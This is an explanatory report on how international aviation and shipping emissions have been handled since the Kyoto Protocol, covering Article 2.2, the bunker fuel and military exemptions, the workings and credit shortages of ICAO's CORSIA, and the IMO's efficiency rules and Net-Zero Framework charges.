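| Duty | Ensure that emissions do not exceed an assigned amount | Pursue limitation or reduction |
| Quantity | 92% to 110% of base-year emissions, depending on the country | None |
| Period | 2008 to 2012 | None |
| Start of talks on the next target | At least seven years before the end of 2012 | None |

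A government could calculate its assigned amount under Article 3, but no such calculation is possible for Article 2.2. Under Article 3, it multiplied its emissions in the base year, usually 1990, by its percentage and then by five, for the five years of the period. The Dutch percentage was 92, before the EU shared out its joint target among its members. With EDGAR's figure of 165 million tonnes of CO2 for 1990, and ignoring other gases, the Dutch amount would be 0.92 × 165 × 5, or 759 million tonnes.

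Article 3 also requires a country to "ensure" a result, while Article 2.2 requires it to "pursue" one. A government could arguably meet its duty under Article 2.2 by proposing a limit in the IMO every year, even if it lost every vote. Annex I countries also had to make "demonstrable progress" on all their Protocol commitments by 2005, but Article 2.2 set no numerical target, so nobody could say how much progress on bunker fuel was enough.

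Article 2.2 also has no fallback, such as assigning the emissions to countries, if ICAO and the IMO fail to act. Neither agency is a party to the Protocol, so the duty fell only on the Annex I governments within them. Most of the other member governments had none.

The rule that keeps bunker fuel out of the national total appears in decision 2/CP.3, which the COP adopted on the same day as the Protocol. The Protocol itself lists "transport" among the sources covered by the targets, without excluding bunker fuel. In the decision, governments recalled the IPCC's rule on separate reporting and urged SBSTA to work further on including the emissions in countries' inventories. In effect, they adopted the IPCC's stopgap for the first round of targets.

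### Why governments settled for this

The official explanation is that negotiators could not find a workable and fair method. In 1994 the ICAO secretariat stressed the need for a "feasible and equitable" one, and American officials later used the same words to explain why the negotiators had failed.

Fairness was a harder problem than feasibility, since assigning emissions to the country where the fuel was sold needed no new statistics. But countries' concerns about fairness are difficult to separate from their national interests.

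Countries with large ports or airports had an interest in leaving these emissions out. Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* (2009), a history by a Brussels campaign group, puts bunker fuel at 10% to 15% of transport emissions in a typical developed country and over half in the Netherlands. At their 1992 level, Dutch bunker emissions would have totalled 195 million tonnes over five years. If the base year had stayed the same, that would have been about a quarter of the 759 million tonnes calculated above.

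But the interests of port countries don't fully explain the outcome. The EU, which included the Netherlands, kept pressing for an assignment rule after Kyoto. The United States was the strongest opponent. It was the largest seller of marine fuel oil, so it too had much to lose from a rule based on sales, but its officials emphasised other concerns.

*Bunker Fuel Emissions* (2000), a U.S. State Department briefing for American negotiators at the sixth COP, explains why the United States wanted ICAO and the IMO to handle these emissions. The briefing, dated 2 November, was marked "sensitive", but the department later released it in full. It says the United States had "pushed for and achieved" the role for ICAO and the IMO, partly because of concerns raised by American airlines. The airlines wanted controls that were consistent between countries and did not support the European call for a fuel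 tax. State Department officials also considered delegation reasonable because countries had not agreed on a rule.

After Kyoto, the EU, Switzerland and environmental groups wanted to assign the emissions to countries. The United States opposed this, with support from the Umbrella Group, a loose alliance of industrialised countries outside the EU, because assignment would have brought the emissions under the binding targets. One American objective listed in the briefing was to "stave off any calls for allocation" under the UNFCCC. In June 2000 the agencies had been asked to prepare action plans for a meeting a year later, and the officials noted with approval that this would delay serious calls for assignment until then.

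The same officials planned to press ICAO and the IMO for workable policies with targets and timetables. They warned that if the agencies failed, other governments would want the UNFCCC to take over. They expected the IMO to do little before 2005, which might anger the EU, and hoped that faster work at ICAO would make up for it.

The briefing is one government's account, written three years after Kyoto for negotiators who had a position to defend. It is good evidence of what the United States wanted, but weaker evidence of why other governments agreed. It also contains at least one clear mistake. The officials wrote that the overwhelming majority of ICAO's members were Annex I countries, but the agency had more than 180 members and Annex I listed only about forty countries.

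Governments probably chose ICAO and the IMO rather than a new body because the two agencies already existed. Both had experience writing international rules for their industries, and Karim and Alam (2010), in *Climate Change and Reduction of Emissions of Greenhouse Gases from Ships*, attribute the wording of Article 2.2 to the technical and international character of shipping. In 1994, however, the IMO's secretariat had reported that the organization had so far given "very limited attention" to the assignment and control of bunker emissions.

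*Institutional Interaction to Address Greenhouse Gas Emissions from International Transport* (Oberthür, 2003) supports part of the American analysis. It found that in their first years of work on these emissions, ICAO and the IMO acted largely because the UNFCCC might otherwise regulate the emissions itself. Since few governments in the UNFCCC wanted to do so, the threat was weak and progress was slow. This suggests that the lack of a fallback in Article 2.2 mattered. If governments had agreed to assign the emissions to countries by a certain date unless the agencies set a limit, opponents of assignment would have had a stronger reason to get the agencies to set one.

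At the fifth COP, in 1999, the EU conceded that countries would not have to count the emissions in the first target period, but it wanted to start work on a rule for the second. In a submission that the Danish Environmental Protection Agency reprinted, it asked for the options to be assessed before 2005, when talks on the next targets were due, but it did not get that deadline.

### The tax exemption for aviation fuel

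The dispute over a fuel tax had roots in the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that established ICAO. It forbids a country to tax fuel that is already in an aircraft's tanks when it arrives from abroad. If an aircraft lands in New York from Paris with five tonnes of fuel left and takes on another 50 tonnes for the flight back, the convention bars the United States from taxing the five tonnes but not the 50.

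According to Transport & Environment, governments gradually extended the exemption to all fuel for international flights and wrote it into a very large number of bilateral aviation agreements, the treaties in which two countries allow each other's airlines to fly between them. A government that wants to tax the 50 tonnes may therefore have to renegotiate with each partner separately. Governments can tax fuel for domestic flights, as the United States does.

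In December 1996, a year before Kyoto, ICAO's governing council strongly recommended that any environmental levy on air transport be a charge rather than a tax. In ICAO's terms, a tax raises money for general public spending, while a charge covers the cost of facilities and services for aviation. ICAO's full membership endorsed the recommendation in 2001. Transport & Environment believes this ended serious work on a fuel tax.

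The exemption removed one of the simplest tools for reducing emissions, and possibly a powerful one. This made a binding target less attractive, though the exemption did not prevent governments from assigning emissions to countries. Transport & Environment cites an estimate, reported by the IPCC in 1999, that a levy raising aviation fuel prices by 5% a year could cut emissions by at least 30% by 2020. Increases of that size would multiply the price by more than two and a half over twenty years.

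### Military operations

Decision 2/CP.3 also excludes from national totals the emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter, which countries report as a separate memo item. The United States raised the matter only at the last preparatory meeting before the Kyoto conference.

The American government had been divided over whether to raise it at all. According to *Climate Treaty* (1997), an internal memo from the month before, the Pentagon wanted a blanket exemption for all military operations and training, and no other agency or White House office supported it. The State Department strongly resisted proposing any exemption in Kyoto because it feared a public failure. Pentagon officials then asked for a package of smaller measures:

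- an exemption for military bunker fuel
- the right to count emissions from American bases abroad in the national total of the United States
- an exemption for multilateral operations, including collective self-defence, peacekeeping and humanitarian work
- a promise to exempt operations and training from any climate programme at home

The United States had reason to ask to count more emissions because its armed forces had shrunk. If its total included its overseas bases, the closures after 1990 would help it meet its target.

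State Department staff suggested putting any exemption in a decision or a statement by the chair, where it would attract less attention than in the Protocol, and the negotiators did so. The National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the Pentagon's insistence drove the campaign for an exemption despite the State Department's concerns.

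The Pentagon got less than it had first wanted. Under the same paragraph of the decision, emissions from other operations count in the national total of one or more of the countries involved. Jet fuel for a training flight within the United States, for example, is domestic fuel. But the ordinary rule for bunker fuel already left much of the fuel for international military journeys out of national totals, so the U.S. State Department considered the international part of military aviation and shipping effectively exempt. The United States never ratified the Protocol, so it never had to apply the exemption to a binding target.

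The 2015 Paris Agreement does not automatically exempt the armed forces, but it does not require cuts to their emissions either, according to a Defense One article quoted in Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015).

### Different duties or equal treatment

Governments brought together two principles that are hard to reconcile when they sent the problem to ICAO and the IMO. The UNFCCC rests on "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that all countries share the task of limiting climate change, but rich countries must do more because they caused more of the problem and can better afford to act. ICAO and the IMO traditionally apply the same rules to every airline and ship, whatever its nationality.

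Article 2.2 can support either principle. Only Annex I countries have a duty under it, so some developing countries concluded that any IMO measure should apply only to developed countries' ships. But the article specifies only who must seek a limit, not whose ships the limit should apply to, and it requires Annex I countries to work through agencies that have their own tradition of equal treatment.

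Karim and Alam argue that different rules for different flags would defeat the purpose of regulating emissions. At the start of 2004, 64% of the world's merchant tonnage was registered outside the owner's country. The flags of convenience that attract these ships belong to countries outside Annex I, so a rule for Annex I flags would have missed about three quarters of the fleet, including the Greek-owned bulk carrier registered in Panama. It would also have encouraged more owners to switch to flags outside Annex I.

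Aviation has a similar problem. If a rule applied only to airlines from Annex I countries, British Airways would pay for its emissions on the London to Dubai route and Emirates would not. Members of an ICAO working group observed that some of the largest airlines, with the most modern fleets, were based in developing countries.

The case for different duties rests on trade patterns and transport costs as well as history. According to Transport & Environment, the IMO's first greenhouse gas study, from 2000, found that only 16% of the tonnage in bulk carriers began or ended its journey outside Annex I. That seems low for a trade that includes Brazilian iron ore, but if it is roughly right, most of this traffic served rich countries. Equal rules would also raise transport costs for poor countries that depend on imported food and fuel.

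Karim and Alam propose that all ships follow the same rule and that developing countries receive financial help. They cite as precedent the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which takes account of developing countries' economic capacity in its article on pollution from land but not in its provisions on pollution from ships.

Governments on both sides used the agencies' procedures to resist action. Transport & Environment blames much of the early delay on the United States and Australia, and later delay on China, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, which led the argument in the IMO that countries should have different duties. At a meeting of the IMO's environment committee in October 2008, delegates spent a day making statements about this principle and never reached the scheduled item on charges and emissions trading.

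### Still on the agenda

SBSTA has not completed the task it received in Kyoto. Until 2005 it worked mainly on data quality. That year its members could not agree on substantial conclusions about the emissions, and for the next few years they postponed the matter from session to session. From the end of 2008 to 2017 they mostly noted the reports from ICAO and the IMO and invited more. In 2018 and 2019 they could not agree on any conclusions.

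The Paris Agreement did not settle the question either. It names neither aviation nor shipping and has no equivalent of Article 2.2. Countries choose their own targets under the agreement, so a government may include bunker fuel in its target even though the fuel remains a memo item.

By November 2024 the members of SBSTA disagreed even about how to describe their own meeting. The entire text of the UNFCCC's *Compilation of views of Parties on possible elements of draft conclusions* (2024) is in square brackets, which in UN drafts mark wording that governments have not accepted. Even the sentence recording that SBSTA had continued to consider the item is bracketed. The document lists three ways to describe the attendance of the ICAO and IMO officials. One mentions only that they were present and gave "some answers", while another notes the information they provided about their progress. The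 paragraph on differentiated responsibilities includes a choice between "reaffirmed" and "recognized".

In the end, the members agreed only to continue the discussion at the next session. They did the same in June and November 2025, so the item carried over to June 2026, nearly 31 years after SBSTA first discussed it. The UNFCCC lists submissions from both ICAO and the IMO for that session.

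## What has ICAO done about aviation emissions?

ICAO's main measure is the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), which its member governments agreed in October 2016, almost nineteen years after Kyoto. CORSIA does not limit how much airlines emit. When international aviation emissions exceed a baseline, airlines have to buy credits for emission cuts made outside aviation. As of December 2026, no airline had been required to hand in a credit, and the first deadline is 31 January 2028. ICAO also has what it calls an "aspirational" goal of net zero emissions by 2050, which binds no country or airline.

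### From Kyoto to CORSIA

Between 1997 and 2016 ICAO rejected or postponed most of the alternatives. Besides discouraging fuel taxes, it decided in 2001 not to develop a CO2 standard for aircraft, partly because it thought market pressure already made them efficient, and did not adopt one until 2017. In 2004 its environment committee dropped a separate trading system for airlines, according to Transport & Environment. That year ICAO's assembly, the regular meeting of all its members, supported governments that wanted to include aviation in their own trading systems, but asked them not to introduce greenhouse gas charges before 2007. In 2007 the assembly voted that a government needed other countries' consent before including their airlines in its trading system. The EU refused to accept this and decided in 2008 to include flights to and from Europe in its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS),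 in which emitters must surrender a permit for each tonne they emit. The United States, China, Japan and others objected. In 2012 the EU limited the system to flights within Europe to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure, and in 2016 ICAO's members agreed on one, CORSIA.

### Which flights count

CORSIA's offsetting requirements cover a flight only if the countries it leaves and arrives in both take part, whatever the airline's nationality. Britain and the United Arab Emirates both take part, so British Airways and Emirates both have to offset emissions on the London to Dubai route. India stayed out of the voluntary phases, so in 2026 neither British Airways nor Air India has to offset emissions from flights between London and Delhi.

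The rule is a compromise between treating all countries equally and giving rich and poor countries different duties. A poor country can stay out, but airlines competing on the same route still face the same rule. However, when a country stays out, the rule exempts every route to and from it. Suppose that participating countries account for 80% of the world's departures and arrivals, and that traffic mixes evenly among all countries. Only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of flights then have a participating country at both ends. If a few large countries join and raise the 80% to 92%, coverage rises to 85%.

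CORSIA runs in three phases:

| Phase | Years | Who takes part | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 2021–2023 | Volunteers, 88 countries at the start | 2019 emissions |
| First | 2024–2026 | Volunteers, 130 countries by 2026 | 85% of 2019 emissions |
| Second | 2027–2035 | Countries with a large share of air traffic, plus volunteers, 134 in all in 2027 | 85% of 2019 emissions |

The pandemic kept emissions below the baseline throughout the pilot phase, so airlines had nothing to offset for those years. Airlines that emit less than 10,000 tonnes of CO2 a year on international flights are exempt.

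### How much an airline owes

ICAO first works out the sector's growth factor, the share of emissions on covered routes that lies above the baseline. Each airline then multiplies its own emissions on those routes by the factor:

growth factor = (covered emissions − baseline) ÷ covered emissions

credits owed = the airline's own covered emissions × growth factor

If covered emissions are 100 million tonnes and the baseline is 85 million, the factor is 15 ÷ 100, or 0.15. An airline that emits 1 million tonnes on covered routes then owes 150,000 credits, each standing for one tonne of CO2.

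Every airline uses the same factor, regardless of how much its emissions have grown. An airline that has halved its emissions to 1 million tonnes since 2019 owes the same 150,000 credits as one that has doubled its emissions to 1 million tonnes. This helps fast-growing airlines and costs older ones more.

The formula also gives airlines little reason to burn less fuel. With a factor of 0.15, an airline that avoids a tonne of CO2 saves about 0.15 of a credit. A very large airline saves slightly more, because its own cut lowers the factor. At an illustrative price of $20 per credit, 0.15 of a credit is worth $3, which comes to about $9.50 per tonne of fuel. An airline that had to surrender a $20 permit for every tonne of CO2 would save $63 per tonne of fuel.

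The baseline changes when countries join, because ICAO recalculates it for the routes covered that year. Suppose new members add routes on which airlines emitted 10 million tonnes in 2019 and now emit 8 million. Covered emissions rise from 100 to 108 million tonnes and the baseline from 85 to 93.5 million. The factor falls to 0.134, and airlines together owe 14.5 million credits instead of 15 million, although CORSIA covers more flights. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, gave the addition of Dominica and Viet Nam as one reason for expecting a lower factor in 2026.

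#### The change in 2033

From 2033 to 2035, growth in the whole sector's emissions will determine 85% of the calculation of how much an airline must offset. The other 15% will depend on how far the airline's own emissions exceed 85% of their 2019 level.

Suppose two airlines each emit 1 million tonnes in 2033, when the sector's factor is again 0.15. The first emitted 600,000 tonnes in 2019, so its own baseline is 510,000 tonnes and its 2033 emissions are 490,000 tonnes above that. The second emitted 1.1 million tonnes in 2019, so its baseline is 935,000 tonnes and its 2033 emissions are only 65,000 tonnes above that.

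- Fast-growing airline: 0.85 × 150,000 + 0.15 × 490,000 = 201,000 credits
- Shrinking airline: 0.85 × 150,000 + 0.15 × 65,000 = 137,250 credits

Avoiding a tonne of CO2 will then save an airline about 0.28 of a credit rather than 0.15. The incentive nearly doubles, but it remains well below the full price of a credit, and the new formula applies only to the last three years of the scheme.

### Who reports to whom

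CORSIA uses a flight's route to decide whether it counts, but each airline deals with a single government, usually that of its home country. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter July 2026* (2026) gives the timetable for 2025 emissions:

1. The airline submits a report of its emissions to its government, after an accredited verifier has checked it.
2. By 31 July 2026 the government checks that the figures are plausible, fills any gaps and sends the data to ICAO through an online registry.
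3. By 31 October governments obtain the growth factor for 2025 from ICAO, which makes its own estimates for countries that have not reported.
4. By 30 November the government calculates how much each airline must offset for 2025 and informs it.

By 31 January 2028, airlines must cancel enough credits to cover all three years of the first phase, 2024 to 2026. Cancelling a credit removes it from the market so that nobody can use it again.

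The reporting works well. According to ICAO, governments reported 99% of global emissions from international aviation for 2024. CORSIA charges airlines, but countries still report the fuel as a memo item, outside their national totals.

ICAO cannot fine an airline that cancels too few credits, so enforcement depends on each government's own law. In 2025, for example, the EU adopted rules requiring airlines based in Europe to monitor emissions and meet their CORSIA obligations on flights outside the EU ETS (European Commission, *Adoption of EU rules on the monitoring, reporting and verification of emissions*, 2025).

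### Too few credits for the first deadline

IATA estimated in late October 2026 that airlines will owe between 169.5 and 214.8 million credits for the first phase, according to figures reprinted in ATC News' *CORSIA* (2026). About 43 million eligible credits were available at that time, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the number needed.

ICAO's own estimate of demand is lower, at 100 to 150 million credits, according to *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026), a report for the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. A rough calculation supports IATA's higher estimate. EDGAR's 2024 figure and the Global Carbon Project's growth rates put international aviation emissions for 2024 to 2026 at about 1.9 billion tonnes. If CORSIA covered 60% to 70% of them, and emissions on the covered routes had only returned to their 2019 level, the factor would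 be 0.15 and airlines would owe between 173 and 202 million credits. Demand could stay at or below 150 million only if emissions on those routes averaged less than in 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the record passenger traffic of 2025. IATA's range corresponds to an average factor of roughly 0.13 to 0.19.

Even on IATA's figures, airlines would offset only about a tenth of what aircraft emitted on international flights in those three years.

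The supply of credits has grown slowly. Barata and colleagues counted about 41 million eligible credits in July 2026, so only about 2 million were added in the next three months. To reach the low end of IATA's range by the deadline, suppliers would have to produce more than 8 million a month. Airlines can also reduce the number of credits they need by using fuels that ICAO recognises as cleaner, including some fossil fuels with lower emissions.

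The main obstacle is a safeguard against double counting. A country that sells an airline a credit, for protecting a forest for example, must authorise the sale and stop counting the reduction toward its own target under the Paris Agreement. That makes the target harder to meet, which gives governments a reason to hesitate. They also need an office and a register to keep track. According to Barata and colleagues, only 14 countries had such arrangements in place by July 2026, while another 86 were preparing or considering them.

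In October 2026 ICAO joined an IATA-led alliance to increase the supply. To mark CORSIA's tenth anniversary that month, IATA announced that the scheme would have mitigated about 200 million tonnes of CO2 by the end of the year (ATC News, *Ten Years After CORSIA, Governments Must Strengthen the Global Framework*, 2026). That figure is close to IATA's estimate of the offsets airlines will owe for the first phase. It can't be a count of offsets already made, because less than a quarter as many eligible credits existed.

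### China, India and Brazil from 2027

Participation will no longer be purely voluntary from 1 January 2027. ICAO will include every country that had more than 0.5% of international air traffic in 2018. If those countries account for less than 90% of the traffic, it will add the next largest until the total reaches 90%. ICAO measures traffic in revenue tonne-kilometres, the weight of paying passengers and freight multiplied by the distance flown. The least developed countries, small island states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

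China, India and Brazil had not joined by July 2026, according to GreenAir News, a trade publication, but all three are large enough to meet the test. Flights between them and other participating countries will count from January, so British Airways and Air India will have to offset their emissions between London and Delhi. The three governments will have to tell their airlines how many credits they owe and make sure the airlines cancel them. The first credits from this phase will fall due in January 2031, on the same three-year cycle.

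The number of participating countries rises only from 130 to 134, but IATA expects coverage to reach about 85% of emissions. ICAO estimates demand for credits in the second phase at 880 million to 1.35 billion tonnes. That is at least four times the top of IATA's range for the first phase, though the second phase is three times as long.

These forecasts assume that governments enforce the scheme. China and the United States had not put CORSIA into national law when Transport & Environment's *Flying blind* appeared in 2026. If that is still so in 2027, CORSIA will formally cover the route from Paris to Shanghai, but European law will require Air France to buy credits while no Chinese law requires Air China to. The two airlines would compete on unequal terms, which the route rule is meant to prevent, and European airlines would have good reason to ask their governments for relief.

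### The European Commission's assessment

EU law required the Commission to report by 1 July 2026 on whether CORSIA was consistent with the Paris Agreement and whether ICAO had strengthened the scheme. Another criterion was that participating countries represent more than 70% of international aviation emissions. In findings published on 17 July, the Commission concluded that CORSIA had not met the criteria.

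Sources differ slightly on the coverage figure. Barata and colleagues report that the Commission found it was below 70%, while a press article reprinted as ALS's *What new EU rules mean for the aviation industry* gives about 70%. Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders, an industry campaign group, puts it at about 60%, according to Euronews (2026). The figures may differ partly because they measure different things. A route is covered only if the countries at both ends take part, so when participating countries account for 80% of traffic, only about 64% of all traffic may be on covered routes.

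The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which accompanied the assessment, cites ICAO's own technical work as evidence against CORSIA. In a paper for its 2025 assembly, ICAO acknowledged that emissions will keep growing above the baseline of roughly 500 million tonnes a year because participation is partial. CORSIA also covers only CO2, and the Commission considers flying's other climate effects, such as those of condensation trails, at least as significant.

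The Commission found possible methodological "shortcomings" in the credits, according to the article that ALS reprinted. It proposed to charge for more flights out of Europe from 2029, deducting what airlines pay under CORSIA, and to reassess CORSIA by July 2032. The EU would withdraw the additional charge if ICAO has strengthened CORSIA by then and coverage exceeds 70%.

The coverage condition may be easy to meet. If IATA's forecast of 85% is right, CORSIA will pass the 70% test in 2027 without any change to its rules, because the large countries' obligations begin then. Whether it passes depends largely on whether the Commission counts countries on ICAO's list or only those that make their airlines comply. The other condition is harder to meet because it requires ICAO's members to agree on a stricter scheme.

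ICAO replied on the day of publication that the extension would undermine the only globally harmonised measure for international aviation and could charge airlines twice for the same CO2. The Commission has proposed a deduction to prevent double charging. IATA said the plan repeated a "historic error" and urged the EU to help make CORSIA more successful instead, in a statement reprinted in ATC News' *IATA* (2026). Both replies, as GreenAir News quotes them, focus on Europe acting alone rather than on coverage or credit quality.

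### How good are the credits?

A credit bought by an airline offsets a tonne of CO2 only if someone else emitted a tonne less than they would have without the sale. Nobody can observe what they would have emitted, so the credit's quality depends on an estimate of this, called the baseline. ICAO has approved ten programmes to issue credits for the first phase, but it lets the programmes decide which individual credits qualify.

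Guyana's forest credits are the most important case so far. Guyana has a lot of forest and has cleared little of it. If its baseline were past forest loss, it could earn few credits because it has little loss to prevent. ART TREES, the programme that issues the credits, therefore lets countries with high forest cover and low deforestation raise their baseline. If forest loss in such a country releases 10 million tonnes of CO2 a year and the programme sets the baseline at 16 million, the country earns 6 million credits a year without reducing its forest loss.

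This adjustment produced 84% of the credits that Guyana received for 2016 to 2020, according to an analysis by Transport & Environment, and the programme has used the same method for the years since 2021. In *Flying blind*, the group adds that the overwhelming majority of credits available at the time came from such adjustments. Transport & Environment campaigns against reliance on CORSIA, but a UN team that reviews credits under the Paris Agreement reached a similar view, finding that these adjustments "do not constitute a conservative baseline or a level below 'business as usual'".

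The case for the adjustment is that past forest loss may not predict future loss. Roads, mines and farms could reach forests that were once too remote to clear, and a system that pays only countries with high deforestation gives the others no reward for keeping their trees. Barata and colleagues list forest credits covering whole countries or regions as eligible and describe them as "high integrity". But the argument supports paying Guyana to protect its forest more strongly than it supports letting an airline emit another tonne in exchange, which requires the forest loss in the baseline to be likely rather than just possible.

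If the 84% share also held for the credits airlines use in the first phase, the airline that owes 150,000 credits could meet its obligation with 126,000 that depend on the adjustment and 24,000 that don't.

The shortage makes stricter standards harder to introduce, because excluding doubtful credits would leave airlines with even fewer to buy. *EU proposes removing additional CORSIA credit quality criteria for Phase 1* (Yadav, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission proposed dropping the additional quality criteria it had planned for the first-phase credits that European airlines may use. According to Sylvera (2026), which sells carbon credit ratings, the Commission confirmed this on 14 July as a gesture of goodwill, three days before it published its criticism of CORSIA.

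## What has the IMO done about shipping emissions?

The IMO has made binding rules on how efficiently ships must be built and run, but none that limits total emissions or puts a price on them. In April 2025 its member governments approved a draft called the Net-Zero Framework, which included a price on emissions. They put off adopting it in October 2025 and again on 4 December 2026. They now plan to negotiate a new text in April 2027, and its rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest.

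### How an IMO rule binds a ship

The IMO's climate rules are amendments to Annex VI of its pollution convention, MARPOL. The annex has 108 parties, which between them register 97% of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, according to Marine Link, a trade publication. Governments negotiate the amendments in the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee. An amendment goes through three stages:

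1. The committee approves a draft, and the IMO circulates it to governments.
2. At least six months later the parties vote on adopting it. MARPOL requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
3. Governments that dislike the amendment can object. If too few do so, it enters into force 16 months after adoption, and no government has to ratify it.

The third stage is called tacit acceptance because a government that stays silent counts as agreeing. According to *Understanding the IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2025), a presentation by REMPEC, the IMO's pollution centre for the Mediterranean, an amendment is stopped if a third of the parties (36 of 108) object, or if parties with half of the world's tonnage do. A few countries with very large ship registers could therefore block a rule that most parties had voted for.

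Once a rule is in force, the flag state (the country where a ship is registered) surveys the ship and issues its certificates. Countries that offer flags of convenience have a reason to be lenient. MARPOL therefore also gives powers to the port state, the country whose port the ship visits. Port state inspectors can check the certificates, examine the ship if they doubt them, and keep it in port until the owner fixes a serious fault.

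Port states must also treat ships from countries outside the convention no more favourably than ships from countries that have joined it. If the owner of the Panamanian bulk carrier re-registered it in a country that had never joined Annex VI, the new flag state would not enforce the rules, but inspectors in Brazil and China still could. ICAO has no comparable check on airlines that ignore CORSIA.

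### The efficiency rules in force

IMO members first passed a resolution on ships' CO2 in 1997. In 2003 they asked the IMO's environment committee to find a way to limit greenhouse gases, and in 2011 they adopted the first binding measure, a design standard for new ships. The standard caps the CO2 a ship emits per tonne of capacity per nautical mile, and the cap is lower for ships built later. The rules adopted in 2011 also require ships to carry an energy efficiency plan.

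A design standard for new ships works slowly. Large ships last about 25 years, so owners replace roughly 4% of the fleet each year. Ten years after the standard takes effect, more than half of the ships at sea still predate it.

Since 2019, ships of 5,000 gross tonnage and above, which produce 85% of international shipping's CO2, have had to report how much fuel they burn. The owner reports to the flag state, which checks the data and passes them to the IMO for its database, so the count doesn't depend on where the fuel was sold. In April 2026 the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee adopted an amendment on access to the database (*Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*). Under the draft approved a year earlier, governments can see each ship's data by name, while the public gets an anonymous version.

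In 2021 the committee extended the design standard to existing ships and added a yearly carbon intensity rating, from A to E. Carbon intensity is the CO2 a ship emits divided by its capacity and the distance it sails. An owner whose ship gets an E, or a D for three years running, must write a plan to improve it, but pays no fine. The required intensity falls each year, and in April 2025 the committee set the reductions for 2027 to 2030. It is reviewing the rating system until spring 2028.

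The committee has also adopted two strategies. These are resolutions, so no ship or government breaks the law by missing their targets. In 2018 IMO members aimed to halve shipping's greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, compared with 2008. In 2023 they replaced this with a stricter strategy, whose targets ClassNK (2026), a Japanese organisation that certifies ships, lists as follows:

| Year | Target, compared with 2008 where relevant |
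|---|---|
| 2030 | CO2 per unit of transport work at least 40% lower |
| 2030 | Total greenhouse gas emissions at least 20% lower, striving for 30% |
| 2030 | At least 5% of energy from zero or near-zero emission sources, striving for 10% |
| 2040 | Total greenhouse gas emissions at least 70% lower, striving for 80% |
| 2050 | Net-zero emissions by or around that year |

### Carbon intensity and total emissions

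On 4 December 2026 the IMO published data showing that the carbon intensity of international shipping was 33.1% lower in 2025 than in 2008, according to *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Total emissions have not fallen by nearly that much. In EDGAR's data, they were 698 million tonnes of CO2 in 2024, 6% higher than in 2015.

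Both sets of figures can be right because carbon intensity is a ratio. The IMO's 33.1% uses a "supply-based" measure, which divides CO2 by the product of the fleet's carrying capacity and the distance sailed. If a ship able to carry 100,000 tonnes emits 3,150 tonnes of CO2 over 10,000 nautical miles, its intensity is 3.15 grams per tonne-mile. If it makes the voyage twice as often, its emissions double but its intensity stays the same.

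With intensity down 33.1%, the fleet's capacity multiplied by distance could grow by 49% (1 ÷ 0.669 = 1.49) before emissions returned to their 2008 level. The two main targets for 2030 are a 40% cut in intensity and a 20% cut in total emissions. If ships cut intensity by exactly 40%, they will meet the emissions target only if transport grows by no more than a third between 2008 and 2030 (0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33).

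A second, "demand-based" figure divides emissions by the cargo actually carried. If the example ship sails half full, its demand-based intensity is 6.3 grams, while its supply-based intensity remains 3.15. In 2023 the demand-based figure was 36.5% below its 2008 level and the supply-based figure was 31.0% below, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025). Supply-based intensity fell by about one percentage point a year from 2023 to 2025, and would have to fall by 1.4 points a year to reach the target of 40% below 2008 in 2030. Demand-based intensity was only 3.5 points short of that target in 2023.

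According to the fuel reports, ships' carbon intensity fell by between 4.8% and 9.9% from 2019 to 2023, depending on the method, but their total fuel consumption fell only from 213 to 211 million tonnes. Burning 211 million tonnes of fuel releases about 665 million tonnes of CO2.

Owners can also reverse part of the gain by speeding up when freight rates rise. Fuel use rises so steeply with speed that a ship sailing 10% slower burns about 19% less on the same voyage. Cleaner fuel would be a more lasting change, but biofuels made up only 1.2% of reported marine fuel in 2025, and not all biofuel counts as near-zero-emission fuel.

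### The Net-Zero Framework

The Net-Zero Framework would regulate the fuel itself. Each ship of 5,000 gross tonnage or more would calculate its greenhouse gas fuel intensity, the emissions per unit of energy it used during the year:

fuel intensity = total emissions from all energy used ÷ total energy used

The unit is grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule (MJ). CO2 equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of CO2 with the same warming effect. The total includes emissions from extracting, refining and transporting the fuel as well as from burning it. Wind power and electricity from shore count as energy used, so a ship can lower its average by using them.

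The approved text contains two targets for each year. Both are percentage reductions from 93.3 grams per MJ, the average for international shipping in 2008. These are some of the values REMPEC lists:

| Year | Base target | Direct compliance target |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 89.6 g/MJ (−4%) | 77.4 g/MJ (−17%) |
| 2030 | 85.8 g/MJ (−8%) | 73.7 g/MJ (−21%) |
| 2035 | 65.3 g/MJ (−30%) | 53.2 g/MJ (−43%) |
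| 2040 | 32.7 g/MJ (−65%) | Not yet set |

A ship that misses only the stricter target, called the direct compliance target, pays $100 for each tonne of CO2 equivalent above it. A ship that also misses the base target pays $380 for each tonne above the base target and $100 for each tonne between the two. A ship that does better than the direct compliance target earns a credit, called a surplus unit, for each tonne below it. Its owner can save the credits for up to two years or sell them to owners of ships that miss the base target. Credits can't cover the $100 charge, so ships between the two targets must pay into a new fund. The fund would reward ships that use zero or near-zero fuels and help developing countries clean up their shipping.

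#### The charge for one ship

Take a ship that burns 10,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in 2028. A tonne of this fuel contains about 40,200 MJ, so the ship uses 402 million MJ. If the fuel's intensity equals the 2008 average, the calculation is:

- Total emissions: 402 million MJ × 93.3 g = 37,500 tonnes of CO2 equivalent
- Above the base target: 4% of 37,500 = 1,500 tonnes × $380 = $570,000
- Between the two targets: 13% of 37,500 = 4,880 tonnes × $100 = $488,000
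- Total charge: about $1.06 million

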